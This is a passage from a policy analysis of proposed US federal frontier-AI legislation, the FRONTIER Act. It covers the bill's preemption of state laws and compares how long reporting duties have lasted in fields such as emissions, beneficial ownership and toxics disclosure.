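A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has little revenue stays in the lowest tier. With $40 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending over three years, it would have to submit only the two kinds of report. With $200 million in revenue, it would have to publish a framework and pay for an audit, although California would still exempt it from the state's own framework duty because the laboratory's annual revenue is below $500 million.

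The bill fixes some weaknesses of the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by writing a thin one and following it. The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach. Each day of a violation counts as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

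For the largest developers, the licensed verifier must judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, which is a harder question than the one the Illinois auditor must answer. The verifier reports at least every six months, and the company has 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about any recommendations.

However, the company does not have to follow the recommendations. Penalties apply to failures such as refusing access or missing a report, but not to rejecting the advice. A developer could therefore receive a damning assessment, publish a summary of it and continue as before. That makes this a heavy version of grade 4, although the minimum requirements for frameworks could bring it closer to grade 5.

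The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so a company could wait 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding to renew the order. Anyone who willfully violates an order could face ten years in prison. The same section would bar every other federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would give companies some protection against improvised restrictions.

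The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That would help keep the law narrow as training runs grow, but it gives officials no way to cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An administration hostile to the law could also narrow it considerably without Congress by issuing a final rule that raises the compute threshold to, say, 10^27.

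### Section 9(b) and state laws

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The bar has no expiry date. The June draft covered more subjects but had a three-year limit, which Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's bill, criticized as "a lifetime in AI" at a panel on December 1, according to Keith.

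The word "substantive" doesn't exempt reporting duties here, because the clause mostly describes reports and disclosures. The word "new" is less clear, and California could argue that SB 53 is not a new obligation if it was already in force when Congress acted. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so the sponsors plainly meant to include SB 53. But a court would give more weight to the text than to a summary.

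The bill preserves state laws that protect minors, laws that apply to businesses generally, most rules for companies that only use AI, and states' rules for their own use of AI. Utah could therefore keep the child protection plan in Fiefia's bill but lose nearly everything else.

Section 9(b) expressly removes the lighter duties that states have passed but leaves room to argue for the heavier ones that Newsom and Hochul rejected, a result its sponsors may not have intended. The clause lists disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not shutdown capabilities or a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. A state that enacted those two parts of SB 1047 could argue that the clause does not cover them, though a court might still find that the law conflicted with the federal scheme.

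### Trahan's outline of November 19

On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released a new outline of the bill that changes section 9(b) to "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By the end of November she had not released the full text.

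Suppose a software company has $600 million in annual revenue, has trained one model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. Under California law, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. The federal bill would put it in the lowest tier because it has spent less than $1 billion. Section 9(b) as introduced would probably cancel the California duty without replacing it, whereas a federal floor should leave that duty in place.

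It is harder to say which law is more protective when each is stricter in some respects. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and the federal bill allows 72 hours, so the federal deadline would presumably replace California's, while California's framework duty would survive. This depends on whether courts compare whole laws or single provisions. If they compare provisions, companies might have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules, which is roughly what the industry wants preemption to prevent.

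### After the midterm elections

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. A copy from early September lists no later action, and the bill was still under revision by late November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes before early January.

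They would do so in a House with a Democratic majority. Lau and colleagues report that in October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This gives Democrats a reason to pass AI legislation, though not necessarily this bill.

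The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more states, and party control was the best predictor of which states passed frontier laws in 2026. The number of state laws that a federal act would have to displace may therefore grow while Congress debates it.

Most of its competitors are positions rather than finished bills. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA also wants one standard, and its chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the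 December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Fiefia wrote a state bill on catastrophic risk but would concede catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, leaving child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

House leaders tried to use the annual defense bill for preemption in 2025, and Congress could still use this year's bill that way in December. Lau and colleagues describe an AI dispute over the bill, but it concerns tighter controls on chip exports to China.

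### Is any live proposal reporting-only?

None of the main federal proposals is purely a reporting requirement. The June order and the September accord impose no duties, and the FRONTIER Act attaches audits and emergency powers to its compute threshold. The closest the Trump administration has come to one is the disclosure standard that Executive Order 14365 directed the FCC to consider. That proposal has stalled, and the order did not link it to compute.

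The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act would keep a light trigger. A developer above 10^26 operations but below the revenue or spending thresholds would owe only transparency reports and incident reports, roughly grade 2, though the Secretary could still suspend its model in an emergency. Biden's 2023 order applied a duty about as light to every company above the compute threshold. The House bill would limit that treatment to smaller companies, while companies the size of Google would also have to undergo audits and outside verification.

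## Do reporting duties outside AI outlast heavier rules?

The oldest AI compute trigger dates from 2023, too recent to show much about how long such duties last. In other fields, governments have required companies to report on their pollution, lending or owners for much longer. Several of these duties have faced a hostile administration or a drive to cut red tape, and in two cases the same government also targeted a heavier rule on a related subject at about the same time.

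| Duty | Kind | Legal form | Companies covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting | Reporting | EU directive | About 90% fewer | Narrowed and partly postponed |
| EU due diligence | Heavy | EU directive | Perhaps 70% fewer | Narrowed and postponed |
| US greenhouse gas reporting | Reporting | Agency rule | About 8,200 sites and suppliers, unchanged so far | Postponed, with repeal proposed (June 2026) |
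| US greenhouse gas limits on vehicles | Heavy | Agency rule | Vehicle and engine makers, now none | Repealed |
| US beneficial-ownership reporting | Reporting | Statute with power to exempt | From about 32 million to under 12,000 | Narrowed almost to nothing |
| US Toxics Release Inventory | Reporting | Statute and agency rules | Same facilities, less detail | Narrowed in 2006, restored in 2009 |

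The table covers well-known disputes, not a random sample, and omits reporting duties that nobody attacked. It can therefore show whether being a reporting duty protected a rule once it was attacked, but not how often reporting duties survive.

### Sustainability rules in the EU

The closest match is a pair of EU directives. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive makes companies publish information about their social and environmental effects. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive makes them look for and address harm in their own operations and supply chains. A single law, Omnibus I, cut both. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* (2026), the Commission proposed it in February 2025 in response to complaints about cost and paperwork. That was nine months before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

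Companies now have to report only if they have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). The due diligence thresholds are 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to the National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). A manufacturer with 3,000 employees and €800 million in turnover therefore has to report on its supply chain but has no duty under the due diligence directive to fix the problems it finds there.

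The reporting directive, though the lighter duty, lost a larger share of its companies than the due-diligence directive. Alcalá-Zamora's *CSRD Omnibus I approved* puts the loss at roughly 90% of those that had expected to report, but the figure is only a rough guide because she writes for a vendor with an interest in the subject. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I The European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) estimates that the due-diligence directive may have lost 70%. The reporting directive had covered much smaller companies, so it had more of them to lose.

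Lawmakers also weakened the duties of the companies still covered. The reporting standards shrank from 1,073 data points to 320, by Alcalá-Zamora's count. For due diligence, lawmakers reduced companies' liability and the possible fines, and delayed the start, according to Exten-Wright (2026), in *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. They also dropped the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees generally remain subject to the reporting rules for the financial years 2024 to 2026, as Janknecht notes in *EU Omnibus I Finalized*, while the due-diligence rules do not yet apply to any company.

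On balance, the reporting duty probably came out somewhat better, because it is operating and the heavier one is not. But it was never cheap to comply with. A report with a thousand data points can cost a company more than some duties to act, whereas an AI developer can write its notice to the European Commission in an afternoon.

### Greenhouse gases in the United States

About 8,200 large emitters have to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end this duty for 46 of the 47 source categories, leaving only oil and gas for separate treatment. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30 (*Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). The National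 Association of Manufacturers had asked for more time (*EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*). Chemnick reports that the EPA expected to finish the repeal by the new deadline. The duty was still law in June, when the EPA corrected a typing error in the extension.

The heavier rules were repealed faster than the reporting duties. On February 12, 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and with it all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars, trucks and engines. The agency argues in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* that it has no power to set such standards without the finding. Ending the reporting requirement took a separate rulemaking.

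The reports outlasted the limits by at least a few months, which is weak support for the idea that light duties last longer. The EPA was trying to end both, and the order in which it finished may reflect little more than its priorities. The two rules also apply to different companies. A fee on waste methane from oil and gas facilities is a closer comparison, because it applied to companies that also had to report. Congress passed a joint resolution voiding the EPA's rule for collecting the fee, and did so before the agency had proposed to end the reports.

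Some companies wanted to keep reporting. The Carbon Capture Coalition objected that a federal tax credit for storing carbon dioxide depends on parts of the program, according to NTD's *EPA Moves to Repeal Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reporting Rules*. The objection did not stop the proposal, but the research below suggests that a reporting duty needs this kind of support.

### Who owns 32 million companies

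The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in early 2021, required most American companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who ultimately owns or controls them. The aim was to help investigators identify the people behind shell companies. A typical small business had to file a short form about a few people but did not have to change how it operated. The duty also had the protection of being written into statute.

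On March 21, 2025, after a year of court injunctions and stays, FinCEN exempted every domestic company from reporting its owners. FinCEN estimated that this cut the number of companies that had to report from roughly 32 million to just under 12,000, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Guts Corporate Transparency Act*. The remaining companies are foreign ones registered to do business in the United States, and they do not have to name American owners.

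The statute is still law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *CTA Reporting Relief*, FinCEN suspended the reporting duty without Congress by using the Treasury's power under the Act to grant exemptions. FinCEN made the change through an interim final rule, which let it act first and ask for comments afterwards.

This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that light duties survive. It also shows that putting a duty in a statute protects it only as far as the statute's exemption clause allows. Officials could similarly narrow some AI duties by raising the compute threshold in the AI Act or, if it passes, the FRONTIER Act, but SB 53 gives them no such power.

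### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. American factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals must report each year how much of each they release, and the public can look up the figures.

In December 2006 the EPA let many more facilities file a short form instead of the full one. According to the agency's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*, a facility could use the short form for most chemicals if it handled up to 5,000 pounds of the chemical as waste in a year. ALL4's *U.S. EPA Rescinds the TRI Burden Reduction Rule* explains that the short form requires only the chemical's name and details identifying the facility. A factory that recycled 4,000 pounds of a solvent could therefore name the solvent without reporting any quantities.

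The change lasted a little over two years. In March 2009 Congress used a clause in a large spending bill to deprive the 2006 rule of any "force or effect", as Bergeson & Campbell report. The EPA restored the old thresholds in April without asking for comments, because Congress had left it no choice.

Senator Frank Lautenberg wrote the clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data*. He had also been one of the main supporters of the original duty in 1986. Congress was able to restore the duty in 2009 because Democrats had won the presidency and both chambers, and people still cared enough to restore it because environmental groups had spent twenty years building tools and campaigns around the data.

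### How long executive orders last

Biden's reporting duty for AI developers rested on an executive order, which presidents can revoke or amend. Of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, presidents later revoked 31% and amended 21%, according to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how Congress and public opinion limit such changes. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method for estimating what affects how long something lasts, and found that both an order's own features and the later political climate matter.

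Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected her data and extended it to early 2021. Presidents had revoked about 1,600 of roughly 6,500 executive orders. An order had about an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the successor came from the other party. Presidents revoked 21% of orders that did something hard to reverse, such as selling land or moving staff, and 30% of the others. A duty to file reports belongs in the second group, since canceling it stops the next report at once and costs the government nothing.

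These averages would have badly underestimated the risk that Biden's order would be revoked, because they include thousands of routine orders, few of which a presidential candidate had promised to cancel. The scale of revocation has also grown. Obama revoked nine of George W. Bush's orders on taking office, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. In January 2025 Trump revoked nearly 80 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one day.

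The estimates are also fragile. One order Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and most of the orders it revoked were obsolete. With the corrected data, Lowande and Poznansky could make several political effects change direction by adding or removing control variables. The result that held up best was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. None of these studies measures the burden an order places on companies, so they can't show whether lighter orders last longer.

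A president's order can outlast later presidents who oppose it if it changes who has political power. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a mathematical model in which a sympathetic president's order strengthens a weak interest group, which then softens opposition to the policy. Biden's AI order had little chance of strengthening such a group because its reports were confidential.

### Why some disclosure duties improve

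In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2002) asked why some disclosure policies improve over time while others become mere paperwork. To be sustainable by their standard, a policy must survive and also cover more of the problem, produce more accurate information and attract more users as the years pass.

They expected most policies to fall short because disclosure imposes costs on a few organized companies but spreads its benefits over many unorganized people, and because the scandal that produced the law soon fades. But some of the policies they studied improved a great deal.

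Mortgage lending is a good example. In 1975 Congress required banks to disclose where they made home loans, in a bill that passed the Senate 47–45. At first banks reported only the number and value of loans in each neighborhood. After a 1989 law they also had to report applicants' race, sex and income. Community groups had pushed for this because they could use the data. A 1977 law required banks to serve the areas where they operated, and regulators looked at a bank's lending record when it asked to merge with another. A group that found a suspicious pattern in the data could therefore threaten a bank's merger.

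By contrast, American unions' financial reports hardly improved in the four decades after Congress began requiring them in 1959. The law makes unions report their spending so that members can spot corruption, but for decades members who wanted a report had to visit a government reading room or pay by the page. In 1997 the Labor Department answered about 8,000 requests from all sources, although the law covered 13 million union members.

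In a later book, *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung and colleagues charted fifteen American policies by how well organized the users are and how many of the disclosers benefit. Policies with both kinds of support tend to improve steadily. Where users are organized but companies gain nothing, requirements expand and shrink as politics change, as roughly happened to the Toxics Release Inventory after 2006. Policies with neither tend to erode. The placements are the writers' own judgments, and the chart doesn't compare disclosure with heavier rules, so it is more useful for explaining differences among light duties than for judging whether light duties outlast heavier ones.

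### What carries over to AI

The lesson about users seems to apply well to AI. Watchdog groups already use SB 53's public frameworks, while its confidential incident reports look more like the union reports before the internet. On this reasoning, the frameworks are more likely to last and improve than the incident reports.

The mortgage case also fits the idea that the EU's notification duty is safer because it supports heavier duties. The lending reports gained much of their force from the separate 1977 law. The notification duty would have this protection only as long as the heavier duties last.

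Food labeling is a less encouraging precedent for state AI laws. Food companies came to support a federal nutrition label partly to avoid conflicting state rules, and AI trade associations want one national standard for the same reason. Such a standard could keep disclosure requirements while replacing the state laws that introduced them.

Crises help too, but not reliably. American financial disclosure improved after collapses and scandals, including Enron's bankruptcy in 2001, and the Hugging Face breach has already led OpenAI to ask California for stricter rules. But in 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year and called for public reporting of serious errors. Half the public heard about it within two weeks, and members of Congress introduced at least seven bills. Doctors' and hospitals' associations objected, and the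 effort stalled within months.

These cases differ most from AI in the number of companies covered. FinCEN could relieve about 32 million companies with one rule, and Omnibus I relieved most of those that had expected to report. A politician gets much less credit for relieving the handful of developers above 10^26 operations, so AI duties may attract fewer attacks of this kind. But a few rich companies can organize more easily than millions of small ones, and they can quietly weaken a duty by narrowing its definitions. The older cases are not a reliable guide to which effect is larger.
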